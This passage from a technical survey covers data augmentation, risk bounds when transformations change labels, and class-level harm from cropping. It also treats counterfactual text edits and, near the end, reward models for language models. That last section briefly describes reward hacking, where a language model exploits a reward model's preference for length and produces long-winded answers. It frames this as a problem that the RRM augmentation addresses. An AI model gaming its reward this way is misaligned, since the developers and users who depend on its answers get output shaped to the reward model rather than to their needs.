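| Pooled augmentation | 99.0%, 93.6%, 58.3% | 81.1%, 49.0%, 54.6% |
| Penalty on squared differences | 99.3%, 95.1%, 65.4% | 78.1%, 51.1%, 55.2% |
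| Penalty on absolute differences | 99.3%, 95.2%, 66.0% | 80.3%, 50.7%, 40.7% |
| Penalty based on the angle between outputs | 99.0%, 93.5%, 29.1% | 80.7%, 47.0%, 55.7% |

On the digits, networks trained with pooling and with the angle-based penalty are almost equally robust, but the invariance score is twice as high with pooling. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the penalty on absolute differences is more than three times as robust as the unaugmented network but has a lower invariance score. A network can evidently give the right label at every angle even when its outputs vary a good deal.

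A perfectly consistent network can still get a low score. Suppose a network gives exactly the same output for every picture of a 7, at every angle. The nearest neighbours of a rotated 7 are then arbitrary, and most of them will be other 7s, so the score is low. To score well, the network would have to give different 7s different outputs, which a classifier doesn't need to do. The score is therefore a better test of whether the network's outputs identify the individual image than of whether its answers are invariant.

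The best penalties improved robustness over pooling by only about 1.5 points on the digits and 2 on CIFAR-10, where the squared-difference penalty also lowered accuracy on upright images by 3 points. Robustness also depends on which copies the penalty uses. In another test with a larger network, Wang, Huang and colleagues averaged accuracy over rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction. It was 45.4% without augmentation, 66.5% when the penalty always used the 60-degree copy, and 71.1% when it used whichever rotation had the highest loss. They recommend combining the search for the worst copy with a penalty on squared differences.

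*Robustness Through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2023) points out that existing consistency penalties do not apply when the transformation changes the correct label, as rotation does in *RotBench*. A penalty can instead compare the losses on the original and the transformed copy, each computed with its own correct label. The developer must still know how the transformation changes the label.

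## What remains of a risk guarantee when labels are not invariant

Most of these training methods treat an original's label as correct for its augmented copies. But cropping can remove the cow from an image labeled "cow", and a half turn can make a 6 into a 9. The damage depends on how often the label becomes wrong and on how training uses the copies. When the copies are pooled with the originals, some labels can be wrong without any loss of accuracy, while a hard constraint that the model predict the same label for both can make errors unavoidable.

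### Copied labels and true labels

Let f(x) be the true label of x and T a random allowed transformation. A developer who tests a model on augmented data with the original labels measures

R_copy(h) = P(h(T(X)) ≠ f(X))

The risk with the true labels of the transformed images is

R_true(h) = P(h(T(X)) ≠ f(T(X)))

If the transformation keeps the label, then f(T(X)) = f(X), and the model is either right by both measures or wrong by both. The measures can disagree only when the label changes, which happens with probability ρ, the label-change rate. Therefore

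|R_true(h) − R_copy(h)| ≤ ρ

A model with an augmented risk of ε has a true risk of at most ε + ρ on transformed data. If it disagrees with 3% of the copied labels (ε) and the transformations change 1% of the true labels (ρ), its true risk is between 2% and 4%. The calculation also requires a true label, such as "no animal", for a crop that shows only grass, so that crop counts as a label change.

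The bound is tight. A model that reproduces every copied label has a copied risk of 0 and a true risk of ρ, while the true rule f has a copied risk of ρ and a true risk of 0.

This also limits the harm that wrongly copied labels can do in training. Suppose the hypothesis class contains f. Since f has a copied risk of ρ, the hypothesis with the lowest copied risk has a copied risk of at most ρ, so its true risk is at most 2ρ. A finite sample adds the usual estimation error. If the transformations change 1% of labels, pooling can raise the error on transformed data by at most about 2 percentage points.

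The risk on natural images has a bound that does not depend on ρ. If training leaves a share p of the images unchanged, mistakes on those images contribute p times the natural risk to the copied risk, so the natural risk is at most R_copy/p. With half of the images unchanged and a copied risk of 3%, the model misclassifies at most 6% of natural images, however the transformations affect the labels of the other half.

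Worst-case augmentation requires a larger allowance for label changes. Let ρ_any be the probability that at least one allowed transformation changes the label of a random image. If none does, the copied and true labels agree on every version of the image. So when the worst transformation is chosen separately for each image, the risks under copied and true labels differ by at most ρ_any. When a single worst transformation is applied to all images, the allowance is the highest label-change rate of any allowed transformation.

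These three rates can differ widely. Suppose 6s and 9s make up 20% of a set of digits, people read one as the other only when it is rotated to within 30 degrees of a half turn, and rotation changes no other digit. A uniformly random angle falls in that range one time in six, so ρ is 3.3%. But the half turn alone changes 20% of the labels, and ρ_any is also 20%. With k equally likely transformations, ρ_any can be as high as kρ. If there are 100 possible crops and each photograph has exactly one that misses the animal, ρ is 1% but ρ_any is 100%, so the per-input guarantee gives no useful bound.

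### Errors that an invariant predictor cannot avoid

A hard constraint gives x and T(x) the same answer. Whenever the transformation changes the label, this answer is wrong for at least one of the two images, so

R_nat(h) + R_true(h) ≥ ρ

where R_nat is the risk on natural images. If the model is only partly consistent and answers x and T(x) differently with probability c, the right-hand side becomes ρ − c. A model that makes no mistakes on either kind of image has c = ρ exactly. When ρ is above zero, a developer should therefore not tune a consistency penalty until all disagreement disappears.

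When the transformations form a group, there is an exact formula for the lowest possible error. An invariant predictor gives one answer per orbit, and the best it can do is to choose the most common label there. It is then wrong on all natural inputs in the orbit with any other label:

lowest R_nat = E[1 − max over y of P(y given the orbit of X)]

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model class can express every invariant function, its lowest possible error is the sum of the total dissent over all orbits. An orbit's total dissent is the total probability of the inputs in it that don't have the orbit's most probable label. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 share an orbit but have different labels, while the remaining two inputs share both an orbit and a label. Every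 invariant predictor must misclassify at least one of the first two, so the lowest possible error is 30%.

The theorem extends an earlier one that assumed all members of an orbit to be equally common. The extension matters for data in which some orientations are more common than others. If 90% of arrows on road signs point left and 10% point right, a classifier that gives mirror images the same label can label every arrow "left" and have an error of 10%. If both directions were equally common, its error would be 50%.

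Wang, Zhu and colleagues also classify the equivariance of each pair of an input and a transformation as correct, incorrect or extrinsic. A 0 remains a 0 under a half turn, so the equivariance is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so it is incorrect. A 4 becomes an image that does not occur among natural digits, so it is extrinsic. Only incorrect pairs raise the error floor, but extrinsic pairs can still do harm when the hypothesis class is limited, as with the birds on swapped backgrounds.

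Regression has a similar error floor. Under squared error, the best invariant prediction is the average target in each orbit, and the remaining error is the variance of the target within orbits. Suppose a model predicts how high a cow's head is in the picture, and the answer is 0.8 for upright photographs and 0.2 for upside-down ones. If both are equally common, the best invariant prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.09. Averaging over orbits removes this variation, which is useful if the variation is noise but harmful if the model should predict it.

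If the transformations do not form a group, chains of transformed images take the place of orbits. For example, a one-degree turn practically never changes a natural digit's label, and ρ is close to zero, but 180 such turns take a 6 to a 9. A hard constraint of invariance to one-degree turns of every image therefore forces the classifier to give both digits the same label, so its risk has the same floor as under a hard constraint on half turns.

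### A 6 that turns into a 9

Suppose that the ten digits are equally common, that a half turn makes every 6 identical to an equally common 9 and vice versa, and that a flexible model can distinguish all ten classes. A predictor that is invariant to half turns must give each 6 and its matching 9 the same label, so it misclassifies at least half of the 6s and 9s, which is 10% of all digits, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

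With pooling, the outcome depends on the probability q that training turns an image. Of the copies that look like an upright 6, a share 1 − q are unturned 6s labeled 6, and a share q are turned 9s labeled 9. With unlimited data, a flexible model predicts the more common label.

| Training | Answer for an image that looks like a 6 | Error on natural digits |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Same as for a 9 | 10% |
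| Pooling, q below ½ | 6 | 0% |
| Pooling, q equal to ½ | 6 or 9, with equal training loss | Between 0% and 20% |
| Pooling, q above ½ | 9 | 20% |

The table also shows when the general bounds are informative. With q = 0.3, training turns 30% of the 6s and 9s, so ρ is 6%. The lowest possible copied risk is also 6%, and the general bound allows a true risk of up to 12%, but the model makes no mistakes because the wrong labels are in the minority for every image. With q = ½, ρ is 10%, and a model that swaps all 6s and 9s has the same copied risk as the correct one but a true risk of 20%, the full 2ρ. The true risk therefore depends on whether wrong labels outnumber correct ones on particular images, as well as on how many labels are wrong. Drawing uniformly from the two orientations, as is standard for groups, gives q = ½, where wrong and correct labels are tied.

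Pooling causes problems even when q is below ½. When q is 0.3, a network trained to predict probabilities would learn to give an upright 6 a 70% chance of being a 6, although people never read it as a 9. Pooling also makes the correct label harder to identify from a small sample. With only 25 independent copies of one shape, the wrong label would be in the majority about 15% of the time if q is 0.4, but less than once in a million if q is 0.1.

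In *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022) propose adjusting the amount of augmentation during training. They minimise the loss on the original images while keeping the average loss on transformed images below a tolerance. They draw the transformations from a distribution that favours those with a high loss, and ideally includes only those with the highest loss. A multiplier γ sets the weight of the constraint. For a fixed γ, the method is equivalent to pooling that leaves an image unchanged with probability 1/(1 + γ) and otherwise draws a transformation from this distribution.

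In the digit example, the correct classifier stops minimizing the total loss once γ exceeds 1. Suppose the loss counts mistakes and the transformed image is the worse of the two orientations. The correct classifier then has a natural loss of 0 and a transformed loss of 20%, since the copied labels of all turned 6s and 9s are wrong. A classifier that calls both "6" has a loss of 10% on each part. The totals are 0.2γ and 0.1 + 0.1γ, which are equal at γ = 1. Above 1, the best choice is an invariant classifier with an error of 10%.

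The algorithm finds γ automatically, but the developer has to choose the tolerance. The constraint allows the correct classifier when the tolerance is 20% or more, but excludes it when the tolerance is 10%. Hounie and colleagues argue that the tolerance is still easier to choose than γ, because the right γ also depends on the sample size, the model and the training algorithm. In this example, the right tolerance follows from the share of images whose labels can change.

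All of this assumes that the label describes how the digit looks. If it records what the writer wrote, a 6 on a page scanned upside down is still a 6, and a half turn never changes the label. But then the image does not determine the label. If scanners turn 5% of pages upside down, an image that looks like a 6 is a 6 with probability 95%. A developer with only upright training pages could teach the network this probability by turning 5% of them upside down.

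### When the data are only approximately invariant

The rate ρ measures only label changes, but transformed images can also differ from natural ones while keeping their labels. The variance results of Chen and colleagues assume that transformations leave the joint distribution of images and labels unchanged, so either kind of change violates this assumption. When the assumption holds only approximately, averaging over transformations still reduces variance but adds bias.

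For example, suppose we estimate the mean μ of a normal variable with variance 1 from n samples, and treat the distribution as symmetric around zero. Averaging each sample with its negative always gives the estimate 0. Its squared error is μ², compared with an expected squared error of 1/n for the ordinary average. If μ is 0.05, the estimate of 0 is better with 100 samples (0.0025 against 0.01) but worse with 1,000 (0.0025 against 0.001). More data reduces the variance of the ordinary average but not the bias of the estimate of 0, so a slightly wrong symmetry helps only when the sample is small.

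Chen and colleagues measure the violation with the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁, the smallest average distance by which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. For any function f of an example, averaging over the group changes the expected value by at most

E_g[W₁(f(gX), f(X))]

In the example above, the distance is 2μ for the sign flip and 0 for the identity, so the bound is μ, which equals the bias. The result for an estimator's mean squared error subtracts the variance that averaging removes and allows for a bias term of either sign. The bias term shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it grows with the estimator's original bias and with the estimator's largest possible value.

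They also extend their risk bound for ERM. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between examples, the bound with augmentation contains the extra term

2L · E_g[W₁(X, gX)]

The factor of 2 has the same origin as in 2ρ. For any model, the risks on the original and transformed data differ by at most L times the distance. The proof applies this bound once to the trained model and once to the best model. With L = 0.1 and an average distance of 0.2, the extra term is 4 percentage points, however many examples there are.

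Here X again includes the label, so the distance must reflect the wrong labels on flipped arrows even if flipping leaves the distribution of images unchanged. For their two-layer network, Chen and colleagues therefore compare original and transformed images within each class. 6s turned upside down are then far from natural 6s, even though they match natural 9s.

Bouyahia and colleagues measure the violation by information instead of distance. They bound the difference between the risk on the original distribution and the training error on the augmented data, which has three parts:

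- the difference between the risks on the original and the augmented distribution;
- the difference between the augmented risk and the training error averaged over all transformations;
- the difference between that average and the training error on the copies actually used.

For losses between 0 and 1, n examples and k random transformations, Bouyahia and colleagues prove that the expected gap is at most

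½ · [√(2·KL(D‖D_aug)) + √(2·I(S; W)/n) + average of √(2·I(E; W)/k)]

in absolute value. D and D_aug are the original and augmented distributions. I(S; W) is the information that the trained model W contains about the sample S when training uses the loss averaged over all transformations. I(E; W) is the information it contains about the random transformations E, given one training example, and the average is over examples.

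The first term does not measure whether a transformation is valid. If training leaves each image unchanged with probability 1 − q, the KL divergence is at most log(1/(1 − q)), and it equals this when no transformed image with its copied label could have come from the original data. A 4 turned upside down with the label 4 contributes as much as a 6 turned into a 9 with the label 6. If training turns every image, the divergence can be infinite. With q = 0.3, the first term can be as high as 42 percentage points. In the digit example, the actual gap is 6 points, and the error is lower on natural digits. The model's predictions differ from 6% of the copied labels, but it classifies every natural digit correctly.

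To relate the bound to the strength of the transformations, they define the group diameter

Δ = sup over z of E_G[d(z, Gz)]

where d measures the distance between two examples. This is the average distance that a random transformation moves an example, for the example that moves most. They then show that KL(D‖D_aug) is at most L_p·Δ/c, provided that the density of the data changes by at most L_p per unit of distance within an orbit and that the augmented density is never below c. The second condition is demanding for photographs, since almost all combinations of pixels look like noise and practically never occur.

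The abstract describes the diameter as a bound on all three terms, but the paper gives no such bound for the second. It proves only that averaging over transformations cannot increase the information about an example, and this proof assumes exact invariance, which already makes the first term zero. For the third term, the paper derives bounds that grow with the diameter. These bounds require that a small change to a training image only slightly changes the distribution of trained models. The version for finite sets also divides by the smallest joint probability of a transformation and a model, which makes the bound useless for large networks unless training effectively chooses among few models.

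The experiments do not show the advantage that the theory predicts for moderate transformations. Bouyahia and colleagues trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, applying random rotations and shifts of increasing strength. The estimated bound rose steadily with strength and followed the measured gap. The KL term dominated, while the two information terms changed little.

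### Labels that were already wrong

Augmentation can also copy mistakes that were in the data from the start. If a share η of the original labels is wrong, then a model that misclassifies a transformed image must disagree with the copied label, unless the original label was wrong or the transformation changed it. This gives

R_true(h) ≤ R_copy(h) + η + ρ

where R_copy now uses the noisy labels. With a copied risk of 3%, 2% wrong labels and a label-change rate of 1%, the true risk is at most 6%.

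Zheng and Teng conclude that the risks of augmentation under label noise may outweigh its benefits. They measure the effect of the noise as the distance between the best predictor for the noisy labels and the best predictor for clean labels. They state conditions under which augmentation increases or reduces this distance, but these conditions do not support such a general conclusion.

The main theorem concerns predictors h whose answers are numbers between 0 and v. Let d be the average distance between the answers of h and those of the best predictor for the noisy labels, and d′ the same distance with augmentation. According to the theorem, augmentation does not increase the effect of the noise if

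d − d′ ≥ E[h(X)] + E[h(T(X))] + 2v

and does not reduce it if d′ − d is at least as large as the right-hand side. Both distances lie between 0 and v, so their difference is at most v, while the right-hand side is at least 2v. Neither condition can hold for any v above zero. Zheng and Teng call the conditions loose, but in fact the theorem never applies.

Another theorem gives a condition under which augmentation makes the noise worse. One version requires the average displacement of the images, divided by a margin r, to exceed a threshold. The proof needs a lower bound on the share of images that move further than r, but it uses Markov's inequality, which gives an upper bound. If 1% of images move by 100r and the others stay where they are, the ratio is 1, although only 1% of images cross the margin. The theorem also assumes that every displacement beyond r makes the prediction wrong, which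 rules out a model that still recognises the cow after a background swap.

A second version of the condition uses the amount of label noise instead of the displacement. It requires the best predictor to fit the noisy labels of the augmented data almost perfectly, which is impossible if the mistakes are random. If annotators flip 20% of two-class labels at random, no predictor can be expected to match more than 80% of them. This version can therefore apply only to mistakes that a model can predict from the image, such as labeling every brown cow a camel.

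Zheng and Teng also bound the difference between the risks with and without augmentation by the sum of a noise term, a displacement term and a sampling term. They assume that the loss changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the prediction. But the proof requires the loss to change by at most a fixed amount per unit of change in the image, so the predictor must also vary smoothly with the image. The noise term is unnecessary because both risks use the same noisy labels. For the loss that counts mistakes, the difference is at most the probability that the model gives different answers for x and T(x), so it is zero if the model always gives the same answer for both, however many pixels T changes.

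In much of their argument, Zheng and Teng show that upper bounds on the error become looser with augmentation, which does not prove that the error itself rises. They report no experiments and warn that their proofs may contain minor errors. They set out to explain experiments by Pereira and colleagues from 2022. As Zheng and Teng describe those experiments, augmentation could improve accuracy substantially even when 80% of the labels were wrong, but it helped little or did harm when the labeling errors depended on the content of the image.

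The digits do show one way in which augmentation can compound label noise. Suppose annotators confuse 6s and 9s with probability η, independently of whether training turns the image. Among the copies that look like a 6, the share with the label 6 exceeds the share with the label 9 by

(1 − 2q)(1 − 2η)

As long as q and η are both below ½, the correct label is still the majority label. But with η = 0.2, turning 30% of the images reduces its lead from 60 percentage points to 24. A learner then needs roughly nine times as many examples to identify the majority label with the same confidence.

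### Estimating the label-change rate

A developer can estimate ρ by drawing random training images, applying one random transformation to each, and asking people to label the results without showing them the original labels. If ρ were 1%, the probability of finding no change in 300 images would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If people find no label changes in 300 transformed images, ρ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The upper limit on ρ after m images without a change is about 3/m, so showing that ρ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such images. If people find three changes in 300 images, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

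The calculation requires independent images drawn from the same distribution, with transformations drawn just as in training. Ten crops of each of 30 photographs do not count as 300 images, because crops of the same photograph tend to keep or lose their label together. The people must also notice the label changes. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in 300 images limits ρ to about 1.25% instead of 1%. Careless labelling makes ρ look too high. Asking the same people to label some untransformed images shows how often they disagree with the original labels.

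A developer could instead measure a model's true risk directly on the relabelled images, but the result would be less precise. For a model with an error of 4%, an estimate from 300 images has a margin of error of about ±2.2 percentage points. The label-change rate does not depend on the model, so the same 300 images can be used for every model trained with those transformations. The developer can then measure each model's copied risk on many more held-out images, without any further relabelling, and add 1 percentage point.

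Most labels in one class can change even when the average rate of change is low. If people check 30 images from each of ten classes and find no changes, the limit for any single class is about 9.5%. A limit of 1% for one chosen class requires 300 images from that class. Checking one random transformation per image also provides little information about ρ_any. If there are only a few transformations, people can check all versions of each of the 300 images. They cannot do this with continuous rotations or crops, but they can check the ones most likely to change the label, such as the largest angles and the smallest crops.

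## Whether real labels survive augmentation: images, text and human preferences

Random cropping, the most widely used augmentation for photographs, cuts a random rectangle out of the image and enlarges it. In the standard setting, the rectangle can be as small as 8% of the original area, so it may miss the labelled object, and nobody checks the crops before training.

### Classes that lose accuracy while the average rises

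In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) varied the smallest allowed crop from 100% of the image to 8% and trained a standard network, ResNet-50, at each setting. The training images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy but lowered it for some classes. Averaged over 20 training runs, accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. The damage can carry over to other tasks. When the researchers kept the trained features fixed and fitted a new classifier to iNaturalist, a collection with 10,000 classes, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

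It is less clear how many classes suffer. For 4.5% of the classes, a statistical test at the 95% confidence level rejected the hypothesis that cropping raises accuracy, but chance alone would produce about 5% even if cropping had no effect on any class. At the 99% level the share was 2.6%, where chance would give 1%, so at least some of the harm is real. For two newer architectures, the shares at the 99% level were 0.7% and zero, no more than expected by chance.

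Balestriero and colleagues suspected that crops keep the label in some classes and lose it in others, so they tested six existing networks on crops of different sizes. On average, accuracy began to drop when less than 30% of the image remained. For some classes, 8% of the image was enough to keep accuracy from dropping, while for others the drop began at around 50%. Using the networks' answers to judge whether a label has survived is a weak form of certification, because networks like these usually train on random crops themselves. If one has learned to answer "academic gown" for a crop that shows only the hat, its answer counts as evidence that the label survived, although a person would disagree.

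A drop in a class's accuracy does not prove that augmentation made its labels wrong. Balestriero and colleagues found similar drops from weight decay, which penalises large weights and does not change the images. In the 95% test with ResNet-50, weight decay failed to help 30.3% of the classes, many more than cropping failed to help.

Part of the apparent harm also comes from the test labels. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even when several would fit. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, rescored the networks with a second set of labels called ReaL. Large models had proposed labels for each test image, and people had judged which ones fit. An answer is correct if it matches any accepted label. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy compared with their best crop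 setting. With the ReaL labels, only 37 did, and none lost more than 11 points. Among the 50 classes with the largest original losses, the average loss shrank from 5 points to 1. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy under the ReaL labels.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which classes the networks confused. They sorted the confusions in the most affected classes into four kinds:

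| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Two names for practically the same thing | 16% | Sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

Confusing "sunglass" with "sunglasses" is hardly a mistake, but cropping a photo of a graduate can change its real label. A crop of the head shows a mortarboard and no gown, yet keeps the label "academic gown". A network trained on such crops tends to answer "academic gown" for a mortarboard alone.

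The confusions may also explain why it didn't help to stop cropping the images of the harmed classes. When Balestriero and colleagues tried this, accuracy on those classes kept falling as they cropped the other classes more strongly. They concluded that the bias spills over from the majority of classes. Kirichenko and colleagues give a more specific explanation, using the example of cars and wheels. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels "car". Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from cropping the car photographs. They therefore reduced cropping for the 50 classes with the largest increase in false positives.

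| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops down to 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Crops down to 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No cropping for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder cropping for classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last policy recovers almost half of the difference between strong and mild cropping on the harmed classes and lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the crop sizes using the networks' mistakes on validation images. But it supports their view that the right label for a crop depends on the other classes in the dataset. For example, "car" would be an acceptable label for a picture of a wheel if ImageNet had no class for wheels.

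The ReaL labels describe whole test images. Neither study had people label the training crops, so neither provides the label-change rate of random cropping.

### Small changes that alter the true label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did have people relabel altered images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Adversarially robust models keep the same answer under any small enough change to the pixels, on the assumption that the change doesn't affect the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the permitted size that turn one handwritten digit into another. After such a change, a robust model keeps its original answer, which is now wrong.

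Their program takes a digit and finds the training image of a different digit that is closest to it after small shifts and rotations. It then moves the first image towards the second as far as the limit allows. In one version, each pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand under a similar limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

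| Permitted change | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels by any amount, by program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

In the second row, half of the successful alterations changed 25 or fewer of the 784 pixels. The last two rows show how much the result depends on the way alterations are searched for. Random noise of the same strength would hardly ever turn one digit into another, so the label-change rate ρ for such noise is close to zero. But judging by the digits altered by hand, the probability that some permitted change alters a digit's label is at least 88%.

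This undermines a guarantee from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues trained a network and proved that it gives the original label for at least 87% of test digits, whatever change of up to 0.4 an attacker makes. The proof is correct, but it covers only agreement with the label copied from the original digit, which people may not give to the altered one. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%.

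A smaller limit does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the nearest image with a different label lies at a distance of 5 from some digit, while a harmless change, such as a slight shift, moves the digit by 8. A model invariant up to 8 gets the nearer image wrong, but a model invariant only up to 5 may still fail on the shifted digit. A limit would work for every image only if images with the same label were always closer together than images with different labels. As Tramèr and colleagues point out, finding a distance measure with this property is as hard as the classification task, because one could then label any image correctly by comparing it with a single example of each class.

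Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why excessive invariance doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. One feature, x₁, is either 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1. It has almost nothing to do with the label in general, but agrees with it in, say, 95% of the collected data. A classifier is then trained to withstand changes of up to 0.99 in each feature. Such changes can reverse the sign of x₁ but not that of x₂, so a classifier that uses x₂ has a worst-case accuracy of 95% and one that uses x₁ has 0%. Training therefore favours the spurious feature, because it is harder to alter. In the digit images, the number of bright pixels may be such a feature, since it helps to predict an 8 and survives large changes.

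Augmentation can counter this by randomising x₂, which removes its correlation with the label and leaves only x₁ to predict it. Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts when training digit classifiers to withstand pixel changes. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, although those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than a network with no such training.

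### Editing text so that the label changes

Text has no counterpart to rotating or cropping an image. Replacing a word with a synonym can change the tone of a sentence, and deleting a phrase can remove the reason for its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore paid people to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and the reverse, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

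This seems the opposite of data augmentation, but it can remove the same spurious correlations. Write c for what determines the label y, here the reviewer's opinion, and s for a spurious feature such as the film's genre:

edit that keeps the label: (c, s, y) becomes (c, s′, y)

edit that changes the label: (c, s, y) becomes (c′, s, y′)

Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. The editors reverse the opinion in each review and leave the word in place, which adds 80 positive and 20 negative reviews. The combined set has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so the word no longer helps to predict the label. The editors don't need to identify "horror" as a spurious feature beforehand, as long as they don't change it.

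The table shows the accuracy of two classifiers on original and edited test reviews. One is a linear model based on word frequencies, and the other is BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: edited | BERT: original | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
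| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

A linear model trained on original reviews does no better than guessing on the edited ones. Training on both kinds removes most of this weakness and lowers accuracy on original reviews by less than two points, compared with training on the same number of originals. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, and training on the mixture gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%. These comparisons use equal numbers of training reviews, but each edited review cost 65 cents, and the original collection contained thousands more reviews that could have been used.

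The second row of the table shows a weakness of such edits. A linear model trained only on edited reviews reaches just 58.3% on original ones, so it must have learned cues peculiar to the editing. BERT distinguished edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. When edits change the label, only the features that editors leave unchanged lose their predictive value, and whatever editors habitually add becomes a new cue. Edits that keep the label could vary those habits, but nothing in them stops a model from becoming too invariant, as the robust digit classifiers did. A pair of texts with different labels prevents this, because a model that ignores the difference must get one of them wrong.

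Kaushik and colleagues also applied the method to a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 69% of the time on the original data, even though the correct label depends on both sentences. The workers rewrote the first sentence so that the same second sentence received a different label. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% on original pairs and 44.6% on pairs with a rewritten first sentence. When trained on a same-sized mixture of original and edited pairs, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. In 2020, however, Huang, Liu and Bowman reported that adding edited pairs on this task gave no better generalisation than unedited data.

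To check these labels, the researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. For the sentence pairs, three workers who had not written the edits voted on each label, and the researchers settled any vote that was not unanimous. They discarded about 9% of the data.

### Invariance without edited copies

Hand editing is expensive, and programs cannot reliably change one aspect of a text and nothing else. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) try to do without edited copies. They aim for counterfactual invariance, as in Wang and Veitch's work, to a factor Z such as the sentiment of a review. They cannot observe what the same reviewer would have written in another mood, but they can check some consequences of this invariance in ordinary data if the data include Z or a proxy for it.

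The condition an invariant model must satisfy depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Suppose a model predicts from a film review whether the reviewer liked the film, and Z is the genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the model's predictions must have the same distribution for every genre among favourable reviews, and likewise among unfavourable ones. When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. If a confounder links those votes to the review's sentiment, which is now Z, the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall.

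Applying the wrong condition can make a model less accurate. Suppose 70% of comedy reviews and 30% of horror reviews are favourable. A perfect model predicts "favourable" at those same rates. It satisfies the condition for films because it is always right in both genres. But it violates the condition for helpfulness votes, so a penalty based on that condition would push it towards mistakes.

Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT on Amazon reviews of clothes. In the simplest experiment, they attached a meaningless tag to the words "the" and "a" in some reviews, so that the tag was correlated with the rating. Then they switched the tags and counted how often the prediction changed. With the right penalty, it changed for 1.4% of reviews. With the wrong penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and accuracy at that rate was much lower.

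In a more natural experiment, the model predicted helpfulness, and the label matched the sentiment in only 30% of the training reviews. When the researchers raised this share to 80% in the test data, the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models with the right penalty lost some accuracy on data like the training data but did much better when the correlation changed.

Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. A model could satisfy them even if it responded to sentiment, as long as its responses cancelled out across the data. The penalty therefore cannot replace a test on edited texts, but there is little evidence that the edits used here left the labels unchanged. In the natural reviews, a program replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones from a list, and vice versa. The researchers thought it plausible that sentiment does not affect helpfulness, but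 readers did not vote on the altered reviews, and some might have found a review full of ill-fitting adjectives less helpful.

### Reward models and borrowed answers

Human preferences raise the same problem in a harder form, because the label depends on many qualities at once. Developers of language models show people two answers to a prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. A common version gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and sets

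P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people preferred longer answers in the data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model's answers become long-winded, which researchers call reward hacking.

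Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, start from the observation that both answers in a training pair normally address the prompt. A reward model can thus get far by comparing length or formatting and ignoring the prompt. Their augmentation borrows answers from other prompts and labels the new pairs by two rules:

- An answer written for the prompt beats an answer borrowed from another prompt.
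- Two borrowed answers tie.

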